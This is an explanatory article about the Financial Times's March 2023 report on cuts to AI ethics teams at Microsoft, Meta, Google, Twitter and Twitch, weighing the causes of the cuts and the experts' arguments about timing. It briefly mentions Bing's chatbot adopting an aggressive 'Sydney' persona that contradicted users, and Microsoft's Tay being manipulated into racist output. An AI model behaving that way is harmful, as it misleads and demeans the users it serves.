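# The Financial Times report of March 2023 on cuts to AI ethics staff at large technology companies

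## What did the Financial Times report in March 2023?

On Wednesday 29 March 2023 the Financial Times, a London business newspaper, published an article headlined "Big Tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns". The newspaper reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all cut people from their responsible AI teams, also called AI ethics teams. These teams look for harms such as bias or misuse in their company's AI products and advise the engineers who build them. Millions of people were then trying AI chatbots for the first time, and experts told the newspaper that this was a bad time to lose such staff.

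The cuts to ethics staff came to dozens of jobs, among tens of thousands that large technology firms had shed, according to *AI ethics staff layoffs across big tech bring safety concerns*, a summary of the report in the trade magazine Information Age. Bove (2023), in the Fortune story *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams*, put layoffs across the industry since the previous year at more than 300,000. Even a hundred ethics jobs would be about one in 3,000 of that total.

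That comparison probably makes the cuts look more trivial than they were, since few people did this work. The share of each company's ethics staff who left would be more useful, but the companies gave outsiders little information to calculate it. Google said it could not specify how many of the 12,000 people it made redundant were ethics staff. Microsoft said that its team had been fewer than ten people and that hundreds still worked on responsible AI. On those figures, Microsoft lost at most a few per cent of its staff in this area, though "hundreds" is not an exact count.

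### What a responsible AI team does

At Twitter, for example, software used to crop photographs automatically for display, keeping the part that it predicted people would look at first. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), a paper by researchers at the company, found that the software favoured white faces over Black ones. The researchers thanked reviewers including Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability group.

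Other teams work earlier in a product's life, before there is anything to measure. At Microsoft, the Ethics & Society team designed a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which designers imagined the harms a product might cause and discussed them while they could still change the product. In *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, a former member said that colleagues would read the company's AI principles and not know how they applied. The team's job was to show them, and to write rules where none existed.

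None of this gives the team power over the product. For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 AI ethics workers at eight technology companies between February and July 2023, around the time of the Financial Times article. Several lost their jobs before the study began or after their interviews. These workers could usually find and measure a problem without much resistance, but getting it fixed was harder because a fix might delay a launch or compete with another goal, and the product's managers made the decision. One applied scientist recalled being told, three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

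The 25 ethics workers interviewed for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) worked at companies that rewarded frequent new products, while the results of ethics work were hard to prove or quantify. A manager looking for savings can therefore see an ethics team's cost much more easily than the harm it prevents.

Responsible AI work has nonetheless become more of a profession. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of industry practitioners published up to August 2025. (Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research.) In the earlier studies, the work was mostly improvised by individual employees who cared about it. From 2023 onwards, researchers more often found specialists with set duties, such as testing whether a system treats some groups worse than others or recording how it fails in use. Yet more than 120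 of the 161 papers mention that companies often gave this work lower priority than other AI development, and many describe the teams as badly understaffed. Research from the year of the cuts shows the move towards specialist jobs, which is one reason not to assume that the work ended when a team closed.

Another reason is how companies organise AI ethics work. In some, a separate central team reviews or advises on AI products across the company. In the embedded model, people inside each product team do this work. A central team can compare products and take a longer view, but it has to seek access to them. One worker interviewed by Ahlawat and colleagues had belonged to a team with its own managers, engineers and designers but no product, so its members had to "go out and find the products to work with". Embedded staff hear about plans sooner, but they may answer to the same managers who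 want the product shipped, which presumably makes it harder to press an objection.

Twitter had closed Chowdhury's own team, but she saw possible benefits in moving ethics work closer to product development if companies such as Microsoft and Meta were serious about it. Both companies gave Fortune roughly this description of their changes. A company that dissolves a central team and moves its members into product groups has cut a team but not necessarily any jobs, and a headline about "cuts" can refer to either.

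### Layoffs, chatbots and two departures from Google

Many of these teams were only a few years old. In *'It's an especially bad time'*, a CNN report from the same weeks, Duffy (2023) traced them to the aftermath of the 2016 US presidential election, when platforms came under scrutiny for their effects on users and politics. Technology companies hired specialists in election safety, misinformation and extremism, and some also formed ethical AI teams.

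Then the industry began to cut jobs. Microsoft announced 10,000 layoffs in January 2023. Redmond Channel Partner's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023) noted that Meta announced another 10,000 in March, on top of a large round the year before, and that observers typically blamed inflation for the cuts. Bloomberg Law's *Twitch Cuts in Safety, AI Ethics Raise Concerns Among Ex-Workers* (2023) put the industry total at more than 200,000 since late 2022. Fortune's figure of 300,000 seems to start from an earlier date.

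The same companies were hurrying to release AI products. OpenAI, a much smaller firm backed by Microsoft, had opened its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine Bing in February 2023, and by late March Google had released Bard and the start-up Anthropic had released Claude. Some users soon found that Bing's chatbot would take on an aggressive second persona called "Sydney" and contradict them. In response, Microsoft limited the number of questions a user could ask in a row. All the chatbots sometimes presented invented information as fact.

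Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who helped lead Google's ethical AI team, lost her job there in December 2020, more than two years before the report. Accounts of the reason differ. Platformer linked her dismissal to a paper critical of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Bove linked it to her criticism of Google's stance on diversity within its AI unit, which Google disputed. A Google executive wrote at the time that she had not followed the company's guidelines for publishing research, and other employees replied that Google did not generally enforce them for anyone else. The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, came out in March 2021, so Google's outside critics could not read the published version when the dispute began.

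Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the ethical AI team, in 2021. Neither departure was a layoff or had anything to do with the economy, and both came two years before Google's general job cuts. They had already shown that a company could fall out with the ethics researchers it employed.

### Replies and reception

DataEthics' *Big Tech Is Cutting Down on Ethics* reports that the companies responded to the Financial Times in general terms, saying they remained dedicated to releasing safe AI products. When Fortune asked Google for comment that day, a spokesperson said, "These claims are inaccurate," and added that Google was continuing to invest in its responsible AI teams. The spokesperson did not say which claims were wrong. Google could have kept investing in these teams while dismissing some of their staff, so the statement does not settle whether it had made cuts. Google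 did not provide staff numbers from before and after the reported cuts, which would have settled the question.

The Washington Post published a parallel report on 30 March, with its own interviews. It covered the cuts at Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon's live-streaming service, Twitch, and also described a pattern of companies pulling back from ethical AI research. It added a sixth company, Snap, where a former employee said that layoffs in the summer of 2022 had included one of its only full-time specialists in machine-learning fairness. The Post did not corroborate the Financial Times on Google. It described the earlier dismissals of researchers and mentioned a responsible AI team that still existed, but reported no new job cuts there.

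Fortune discussed the cuts alongside an open letter that was in the news the same day. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dates the letter 22 March, but the press began covering it a week later. Kahn (2023) reported the first signatures on the morning of 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. Musk, who had closed Twitter's ML ethics team the previous November, was among the first to sign. The institute had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May, and the count later passed 31,000.

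The letter and the article both raised concerns about speed, and commentators tended to conflate them, but the letter does not mention companies' own ethics staff. Its signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety rules during the pause, outside experts to audit compliance, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause voluntarily. Chowdhury thought attention to such distant questions could distract from present ones. She told the Post that companies selling chatbots would first face problems like keeping a bank's chatbot from producing racial slurs.

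A lawyer at the US Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, also commented on such cuts. On 1 May 2023, Michael Atleson wrote in a post called *The Luring Test* that it was "perhaps not the best time" for firms to remove staff devoted to AI ethics. He added that if the commission investigated how a company handled risk, these reductions "might not be a good look". The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, in *FTC Warns About AI and the Engineering of Consumer Trust*, presumed that he was referring to recent news of one big company firing its ethics team. That fits the Microsoft story better than a list of five companies, so the warning is weak evidence that the Financial Times article had influence.

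Much of what the article covered had already been reported. Meta had dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, and Twitter had made its cut in November. Platformer had broken the Microsoft story earlier in March, and by the 14th Meyer (2023) had discussed it in Fortune's newsletter, in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*. Bove noted that other publications had first reported many of the layoffs in the newspaper's roundup. He cited the Financial Times for the cuts at Google, Twitch and Twitter, though Wired had written about the Twitter team in February. A former member of the Twitch team confirmed that cut to the Post within a day. The claim about Google, which was denied, relied on an unnamed source and did not include a number.

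The Financial Times's main contribution was to group these cuts together. They had separate causes: a reorganisation at Meta, a change of owner at Twitter and company-wide savings at Microsoft, Google and Twitch. Grouping them made the industry appear to be giving up on AI ethics work just as it released the products that most needed it.

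## What was cut at each company, and was the AI race the reason?

Between September 2022 and March 2023, Meta, Microsoft, Twitter and the Amazon subsidiary Twitch each closed an ethics team. Google kept its teams but laid off at least three people who worked on ethics. Twitter and Twitch dismissed almost everyone on their teams, while Meta moved most of its team to other jobs. Microsoft moved most of its team to other jobs in October 2022 and laid off the rest five months later.

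| Company and team | Largest known size | Date | People affected | Laid off or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Responsible Innovation | 20 to 24 | September 2022 | Whole team | Most moved; no exact number |
| Microsoft, Ethics & Society (reorganisation) | About 30, in 2020 | October 2022 | All but about seven | Most moved |
| Twitter, ML ethics | 18 | 3–4 November 2022 | All but one | Laid off |
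| Google, responsible AI | Unknown; about 100 in 2021 | January 2023 | At least three | Laid off |
| Microsoft, Ethics & Society (closure) | About seven by then | 6 March 2023 | Seven | Laid off |
| Amazon (Twitch), responsible AI | A handful | March 2023 | Whole team | Laid off |

The counted layoffs total about 27: seven at Microsoft, 17 at Twitter and three at Google. Twitch laid off a handful more, and Meta perhaps a few. The Financial Times put the number of staff affected "in the dozens", which is barely accurate unless it also counted people whom Meta and Microsoft had reassigned.

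### Microsoft

The Financial Times reported that Microsoft disbanded its Ethics & Society team in January 2023, cutting fewer than ten roles, and that hundreds of people still worked in its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's AI rules. The newspaper was right about the closure and the number of roles cut, but it got the month wrong, and the "hundreds" almost certainly did not all work in that office.

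Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton had published a much fuller account in Platformer on 14 March. The team peaked in 2020 at roughly 30 engineers, designers, philosophers and others. A reorganisation in October 2022 left about seven. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, then met the team, and Platformer obtained a recording. He told them that the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he did not think he would, because "the pressures remain the same".

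Montgomery also assured them that the team was "evolving" and would not disappear, and that people inside the product teams would take on more of its work. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members joined a video call that Microsoft had billed as a "business critical update", and learned that the company was closing the team.

Microsoft's team had 30 people in 2020 and seven after the reorganisation, but nobody has published its size just before the reorganisation, so the number moved may not have been 23. Four people familiar with the team confirmed to the New York Times that most members went to other groups in October (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, 2023). The Times dated the final layoffs to mid-March, when Platformer published the story, but the staff had heard about a week earlier.

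Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* on 1 May 2023 that winding down the rest of the team had affected seven people. She said nearly 350 people across Microsoft worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time and the rest as a core part of their jobs. If the seven had worked on it full time and are not counted among the 129, Microsoft lost about one in twenty of its full-time specialists. She said Microsoft closed the team because it had found that spreading responsible AI work across the business worked better than giving it to a single team.

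The Financial Times probably got the month wrong by giving the Ethics & Society closure the date of the general layoff announcement. Nadella (2023), in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, told staff on 18 January that the 10,000 job cuts would continue until the end of the company's third fiscal quarter, at the end of March. The closure fell within this period, and only some people heard on 18 January whether they were leaving. The Washington Post and Bove also grouped the closure with the January layoffs.

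Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw told the Post that the "hundreds" worked on these issues "across the company". Crampton's 350 likewise included people in engineering, research and sales, and she gave no separate number for the Office of Responsible AI. Most of the people Microsoft counted also had other duties, but a reader of the Financial Times could picture a central office of several hundred people taking over from the seven.

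### Twitter and Twitch

The Financial Times said little about Twitter except that its new owner, Elon Musk, had cut more than half the workforce, including the small ethical AI team. Gizmodo had already found posts announcing the team's cuts from around half a dozen former members. They were written on the night of 3 November 2022 and the following day, about a week after Musk completed his purchase. Kristian Lum, one of the researchers, wrote that the company had let go the entire team "minus one".

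The Post later reported that the team had 18 members, so 17 people lost their jobs, or 18 if the figure excludes Chowdhury, the team's leader. Bove wrote that Twitter dismissed the team days before the first mass layoffs, but Gizmodo reported that the layoffs began with the team's dismissal. Twitter did not respond to any of the reporters who contacted it.

The newspaper's evidence about Amazon concerned only Twitch, not the cloud business through which Amazon sells machine learning to other firms. Twitch announced just over 400 layoffs on 20 March 2023 (Kerr, 2023). In *Twitch lays off employees via Google Meet video calls*, Liao listed Responsible AI among the teams affected, along with marketing, customer support, and trust and safety. The Post described the team as a handful of people in a company of about 2,500. Twitch had set up the team to look for discrimination in its algorithms,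 including those that recommend streamers to viewers.

A person familiar with the cut told the Financial Times that Twitch was making every team with an AI product accountable for bias. But a former member of the responsible AI team told the Post that colleagues who had worked on bias as part of other jobs had moved to other topics. Twitch declined to comment to either newspaper.

### Meta

Meta dissolved its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. The team had about 20 people according to the Financial Times, and roughly two dozen according to *Facebook Parent Meta Cuts Responsible Innovation Team* (Wall Street Journal, 2022). Eric Porterfield, a Meta spokesman, told the Journal that most former members would continue similar work elsewhere in the company, though Meta did not guarantee them new jobs. He said Meta preferred to put its resources for safe and ethical product design into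 teams that worked on more specific issues.

That was a forecast, but by March 2023 Meta could report the outcome. It told Bove that most of the team were still at the company and now worked directly with product teams. Meta did not publish a number, but if most of the 20 to 24 people stayed, probably ten or fewer left. Some may have left by choice. Zvika Krieger, who had led the team, left in 2022, before Meta closed it, according to Engadget's *Meta dissolves team responsible for discovering 'potential harms to society' in its own products*.

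The closure of Responsible Innovation is easy to confuse with that year's reorganisation of Responsible AI, a different team at Meta. In June 2022, Meta (2022) announced that it was handing its AI systems back from a central organisation to the product groups, and that the Responsible AI team would join the Social Impact team. It announced no job losses in the team. Meta was already breaking up its central AI organisation three months before it dissolved Responsible Innovation.

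### Google

The Financial Times relied on one unnamed source for its claim that Google had cut jobs, and Google dismissed the claim as inaccurate. Three weeks later, Bloomberg published evidence that the newspaper had been right. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. It reported that the responsible AI team had lost at least three people in the January layoffs, including its head of governance and programs. A Google spokesperson gave Bloomberg the same general assurance that Fortune had received, but the article included no denial of the three departures.

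Marian Croak, Google's head of AI ethics, announced in May 2021, after the dismissals of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, that the company would double its AI ethics research staff to 200. A year later, Google declined to give Tech Brew a headcount for its article *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light on details*. Alex Hanna, a researcher who had left Google that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", while Croak said the teams were still growing. Losing three people would cut a staff of 100 by 3% and a staff of 200 by 1.5%. Without a figure for 2023, outsiders cannot tell whether the January layoffs reversed two years of growth or barely interrupted it.

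### Cost-cutting, a new owner or competition

By the time ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, Meta had dissolved its ethics team, Microsoft had moved most of its team elsewhere, and Twitter had dismissed all but one member of its team. Public enthusiasm for chatbots therefore cannot explain these decisions, which account for most of the people affected. It could have influenced only the later cuts at Google, Microsoft and Twitch.

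All five companies were trying to save money, which is enough to explain the layoffs but explains less well who was chosen. Twitter dismissed about half its staff in the first round, but at least 17 of the 18 people on its ethics team. Twitch cut about 16% of its workforce, including its whole responsible AI team, and Microsoft cut less than 5% of its workforce, including all seven people who remained in Ethics & Society. These comparisons exaggerate the pattern, since the Financial Times was looking for ethics teams that had lost people, and managers tend to close a small team completely or leave it alone. Still, it is plausible that, as Chowdhury told the Post, companies see AI ethics as "a cost center, not a revenue center" and many were thinking about the short term.

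At Twitter, the change of owner mattered most. Musk said he had no choice about the layoffs because the company was losing more than $4 million a day, though Fortune (2022) noted that he gave no details of the losses. Saving money did not require him to remove nearly every ethics researcher, and he closed the company's human rights team in the same round. The researchers had expected the cuts, and six former employees told Wired that the team had hurried to publish its studies before the sale went through, according to Business Insider. Chowdhury partly blamed ideology. In remarks republished by the Berkman Klein Center, she said some people mistook ethics work, which was scientific, for a "woke liberal agenda." Musk was reportedly recruiting for a rival to ChatGPT by early 2023, but that was months after he dismissed the team.

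Meta seems to have made its decision partly to save money and partly to reorganise. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) recounts that in July 2022 the company reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said many teams would shrink. He favoured projects that could bring growth soon or that served the metaverse, his plan for an immersive version of the internet. Meta may well have wanted fewer obstacles to new products, but those products were not yet chatbots. Later, in January 2023, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) carried a report that Meta employees were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

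Twitch attributed its cuts to slow growth in users and revenue, and there is little reason to doubt this. It was not selling a chatbot, and its ethics team worked on fairness for its streamers.

Google was plainly racing. Its leaders declared a "code red" in December 2022. That month, Bloomberg reported, Jen Gennai, who led the separate Responsible Innovation team, told her staff to expect compromises. She said products still had to score 100% on child safety before release, but 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness. In a recording reviewed by the New York Times, Gennai said Google's top lawyer had told the executives on a review council that releasing AI was "the company priority". When two of her reviewers recommended in March 2023 that Google block the release of Bard, she removed the recommendation from their document, according to people familiar with the process. Gennai told the Times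 that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had added risks to the document.

Competition weakened ethics review at Google by changing what reviewers could demand. No source connects competition to the three layoffs, which were a tiny part of a cut of 12,000 jobs.

The case for competition as a cause is strongest at Microsoft, which was racing Google in AI years before ChatGPT. Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft's CTO to CEO Satya Nadella and Bill Gates*, described a message in which Scott said he was "very, very worried" about how far the company trailed Google in training AI models. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, after seeing OpenAI's newest model, Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI, according to the New York Times. The reorganisation of Ethics & Society followed in October. Microsoft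 told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year.

Montgomery's recorded remarks are the only direct evidence from any of the five companies that links this kind of pressure to a decision about ethics staff. Other documents show the same hurry. Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, wrote in March 2023 that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry then about things the company could fix later, but he was writing about products.

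Even the recording is limited evidence that the AI race was the reason. Montgomery's quoted words are about the speed of releases, and only Platformer's paraphrase gives the pressure as his reason for moving the team. His refusal to reconsider, "cause unfortunately the pressures remain the same", suggests the paraphrase is fair. But he was also explaining why staff were moving into product teams, where they could have had more influence on the products Microsoft was rushing out. Scott, one of the two leaders he named as the source of the pressure, co-chaired the company's Responsible AI Council when Crampton described it in May 2023.

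The reasons for the final seven layoffs are less clear. In December Montgomery was still telling the remaining members that their work was vital and that more teams would need their help, and they were meeting daily with the group building the Bing chatbot. Three months later Microsoft closed the team during a company-wide round of job cuts. In his January memo, Nadella justified saving money by saying that customers were spending more carefully, but he also called AI the next major wave of computing and promised to keep hiring in strategic areas. Seven salaries would be a tiny fraction of the $1.2 billion charge that Microsoft took for severance, hardware changes and office leases. The company was moving money towards AI products and decided it could do without this team.

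## Why did experts say the timing was wrong, and how strong was their argument?

The Financial Times quoted three experts who were worried. One of them, Andrew Strait, had researched ethics and policy at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, before becoming an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. He found it "shocking" how many responsible AI staff were losing their jobs "at a time when arguably, you need more of those teams than ever". He also thought companies were already pushing this work aside to compete and get products to market.

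Josh Simons, a former AI ethics researcher at Facebook who wrote *Algorithms for the People*, called the teams "among the only internal bastions" that kept engineers thinking about the people their systems affected. Without them, he said, advertising would drive the algorithms, at the expense of children, vulnerable people and democracy. The newspaper also quoted Michael Luck, director of King's College London's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, but on the technology rather than the layoffs. He said that nobody could fully anticipate the effects of the new technologies and that it was crucial to pay attention to them.

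A day later, Timnit Gebru told the Washington Post that the companies seemed to be "in a race" and to regard anybody doing anything else as useless. Rumman Chowdhury thought smart companies knew that losing this work would hurt them in the long run. Apart from Luck, all these experts had worked on AI ethics for a large technology company, and Gebru and Chowdhury had lost those jobs. They knew the work firsthand but also had reasons to think highly of it.

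### The argument in steps

None of the five experts made the whole argument, but their remarks combine to form it. Chatbots and image generators were new, millions of people were starting to use them, and they failed in ways their makers had not foreseen. Companies paid responsible AI teams to look for such failures, while the race to release products discouraged everyone else from doing so. A company that cut its team in early 2023 was therefore losing the people most likely to catch a problem at a time when a missed problem would reach more users than before.

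The Bing chatbot's "Sydney" persona was good evidence that the products could surprise their makers. Microsoft blamed users' leading prompts, but it had known for seven years that the public would provoke a chatbot. In 2016 it took an earlier one, Tay, offline after users manipulated it into racism and Holocaust denial. Two people who worked on generative AI at different companies told Ahlawat and colleagues that some later faults, which dominated the news after a release, were already known inside the company, but that nobody had made fixing them a priority.

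This complicates Luck's point. If nobody could foresee a failure, an ethics team would be useful only for noticing the damage early. If the staff did foresee it, they would be useful before the launch, but the company might launch anyway.

The claim about millions of users is the easiest to support. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Bing had 100 million daily users, a third of them new since Microsoft relaunched it with OpenAI's technology. Not all of them used the chatbot, but even a small share would be millions.

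Only some of the teams were looking for failures in these products. Microsoft's Ethics & Society team spent its last months on the risks of OpenAI's models, while the teams at Twitter, Twitch and Meta worked on social media and streaming. Losing those three teams may have done harm, but the chatbot boom did not obviously make that harm worse. Of the five companies, only Microsoft and Google were then bringing rivals to ChatGPT to the public. OpenAI, whose products had started the boom, told the Post that it was expanding its teams for policy research, trust and safety, and alignment, which means making AI systems behave as intended.

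Other evidence suggested that the race discouraged caution. Current and former Facebook and Google employees told the Post that companies that used to take feedback from internal teams raising questions were now moving faster to keep up with competitors. Microsoft's John Montgomery had described the same pressure in his recorded meeting. At another company, a product manager told Ahlawat and colleagues that the manager's team tried to keep track of launches, but product groups sometimes kept the dates secret.

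Lawyers and publicists also look for trouble, so it is too strong to say that everyone else had a reason not to. Ethics workers in the same interviews found that raising legal risk was the most effective way to change a product. One said that a single lawyer citing a regulation would override any amount of disagreement from executives. But lawyers look for harm to the company, which is not always the same as harm to other people. A manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk, there was "virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

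The argument also depends on the experts' unstated assumption that companies would act on what their ethics teams found. The best documented test of this assumption comes from Microsoft.

### The Bing Image Creator memo

In 2022 Microsoft was preparing to release Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written descriptions. Ethics & Society wrote a memo about the tool's risks, and Platformer later published extracts. In testing, a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography, produced images that were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Platformer did not report how many artists' names the testers tried or who compared the pictures, so the result shows that the tool could imitate artists closely but not how often it did.

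OpenAI had changed its terms that year to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team thought it "ethically suspect" to tell someone who had typed a prompt that they fully owned what was in effect a copy. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and that many did not know it could be.

In the memo, the team presented much of this as a business problem. It wrote that complaints from artists and bad publicity could damage Microsoft's brand, and that the risk was serious enough to need a remedy before the damage occurred. Ethics workers elsewhere used similar tactics. One interviewee in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams, and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product.

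The team proposed several remedies, such as blocking prompts that named living artists or creating a marketplace for artists' work that would appear when someone searched for an artist's name. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and released the tool in a handful of countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the concerns in the memo, and that the memo had led to more work by its responsible AI team. Both accounts could be true, since Microsoft may have made other changes. Platformer gave no details of those changes, so readers cannot judge whether they addressed the copying.

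The memo is good evidence of the team's foresight, because the team had identified a real dispute months before it reached court. In February 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes an image generator that competes with Bing Image Creator, for allegedly misusing more than 12 million of its images. The lawsuit concerned Stability AI's training data, so it does not show that Bing Image Creator harmed anyone.

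The memo also suggests that the team had limited power. If Microsoft changed the tool in response to the memo, the team must have written it before the October launch, when it probably still had more than the seven members left after that month's reorganisation. Even then, the team failed to get two of its main remedies, so keeping the last seven people in March 2023 would not have guaranteed a better result the next time.

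The team may still have been useful. Microsoft said the memo led it to change the product, and without Ethics & Society perhaps nobody would have run the test or written down the result. Platformer also pointed out that written warnings can cause a company legal trouble if they come out in a lawsuit. That gives managers a reason to prefer fewer memos, whether or not the warnings are correct.

### How much ethics staff could change

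One memo cannot show how such teams usually fare, but two interview studies from before the Financial Times report describe similar limits at other companies. Sanna Ali and three colleagues, one of whom worked at Google, interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Most interviewees were current or former ethics workers, and four worked in machine learning without a focus on ethics. The researchers contacted more than 150 people. Many declined, often because of nondisclosure agreements or privacy worries, so the study may have missed some of the worst conflicts.

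The ethics workers mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they had little authority to delay a launch. They depended on personal relationships, which frequent reorganisations broke up. One intern had three bosses in three months. Pressing an objection could also be risky. A man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day without protection.

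A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams could not keep auditing every product. The researchers also asked ten product managers they knew at large firms about responsible AI teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team at their company. The sample is tiny and informal, but a team that product managers have never heard of is not much of a safeguard.

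For the second, older study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations in late 2019. Chowdhury, then at the consultancy Accenture, was a co-author. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone rather than in a team. Their organisations usually acted only when bad publicity or the law forced them to. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models it was about to deploy. This supports Strait and Simons, because a company may learn of a problem from the press if nobody there has the job of looking for one.

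The authors also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed how a typical AI company could do better. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to outside board members, to have a final veto over an AI system. Ethics & Society had no such veto over Bing Image Creator.

Gebru told the Post that she had come to see companies' internal ethics efforts as "window dressing", which they were quick to discard when it was inconvenient or they needed to save money. If the teams were only for show, closing them during a chatbot boom did little extra damage, so her criticism weakens the argument that the timing was wrong.

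She was probably right about some companies' motives, but Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers did win changes by persuasion, though inconsistently. An applied scientist described one case to Ahlawat and colleagues. Before a generative AI product was released, the ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused to limit a feature it was keen to sell, but accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. A company that cut its ethics team was more likely to lose partial improvements like this one than a check that would have stopped a bad launch.

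### Central teams and the embedded model

Natasha Crampton of Microsoft had a different objection, which was that the company had reorganised the work rather than abandoned it. It had copied the way it already handled privacy, security and accessibility. Each main business group had a senior leader in charge of responsible AI, and the company trained a network of "champions" among employees with other jobs. Some former members of Ethics & Society joined user research and design teams. Microsoft also invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells customers access to models such as GPT-4.

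Interviews by Ali and colleagues partly support her. The people they interviewed had their best experiences when a product team consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came to them only after training a model. Embedding does not guarantee early access. The applied scientist's team had tried embedding itself in several product groups, but it joined each project at a different stage and with a different view of the product. The same scientist thought that when responsible AI staff were not involved, product teams would choose a "band-aid" fix nine times out of ten.

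Chowdhury saw advantages in embedding if companies were serious about it, and that condition matters more than where the staff sit. Deng and colleagues suggest what this would involve. They recommend building responsible AI checks into ordinary product reviews and launch decisions, but also making particular people responsible for the results, employing dedicated staff, and giving employees a way to raise concerns with someone who has authority. Microsoft had much of this on paper, including full-time specialists, a council of senior leaders and a central office that reviewed sensitive uses of AI. Crampton did not say how often any of them had delayed or stopped a product.

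Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had visited Microsoft several years earlier and believed its commitment was sincere, but she told Meyer that its ethics work was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team in the centre. Microsoft kept central oversight through its Office of Responsible AI but cut the central group that helped designers apply the office's rules. One employee said this left a gap in the overall design of AI products.

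Researchers have done little to settle which arrangement works better. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) notes that much of the literature concerns centralised organisations or technology firms, and suggests that companies may be able to govern AI without a central review body. *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025) reports interviews with 25 AI practitioners at a large technology company, some in teams devoted to one product and others in central teams. All had access to company-wide training, but their own teams' policies typically guided their daily work. This suggests that central rules may affect a product only to the extent that its team applies them. However, the study examined how the company considered disabled people, and did not compare which kind of team caught more problems.

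Most other evidence comes from asking staff about their experience. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the studies covered older kinds of AI rather than chatbots and image generators. Crampton's claim that embedding worked better is therefore based on Microsoft's own judgement, and Bryson's doubt is likewise based on her own judgement.

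A mandatory review before release may matter more than where in the company the ethics staff work. At some of the companies Ahlawat and colleagues studied, a product had to pass a responsible AI review as well as the usual privacy and security checks. One participant recalled that staff had to go "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part until leaders made the review compulsory. Such reviews gave ethics workers more leverage, but not control. The applied scientist who was told before a major launch that the findings did not matter worked at a company with a well-defined release procedure.

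### Whether engineers should decide

Simons had his own doubt about ethics teams. In 2020, after the police murder of George Floyd, Instagram set up a group called IG Equity to work on "algorithmic justice". One aim was to adjust the app's algorithm to boost discussions of race and highlight the profiles of marginalised people. Simons told the Financial Times that such teams could change biased systems, but that "engineers should not be deciding how society is shaped".

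Simons's doubt fits awkwardly with his praise for internal bastions, but he could reasonably hold both views. Staff who find a bias are useful even if they are the wrong people to decide what a fair society looks like. His doubt is a good argument for outside rules but a poor one for layoffs, because closing the team leaves that decision to product managers rather than the public, and product managers have less time to think about it and more reason to care about growth.

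Many ethics workers wanted regulation. Those Ali and colleagues interviewed agreed that it would make executives take their work seriously, especially if it came with fines, and some hoped it would define what counted as fair. But they also worried about crude requirements, such as making every platform collect demographic data about its users. When Microsoft released Bing Image Creator, the law on AI imitations of artists' work was unsettled, so the company decided for itself how much copying to allow.

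## What happened to the teams afterwards, and did the feared harms follow?

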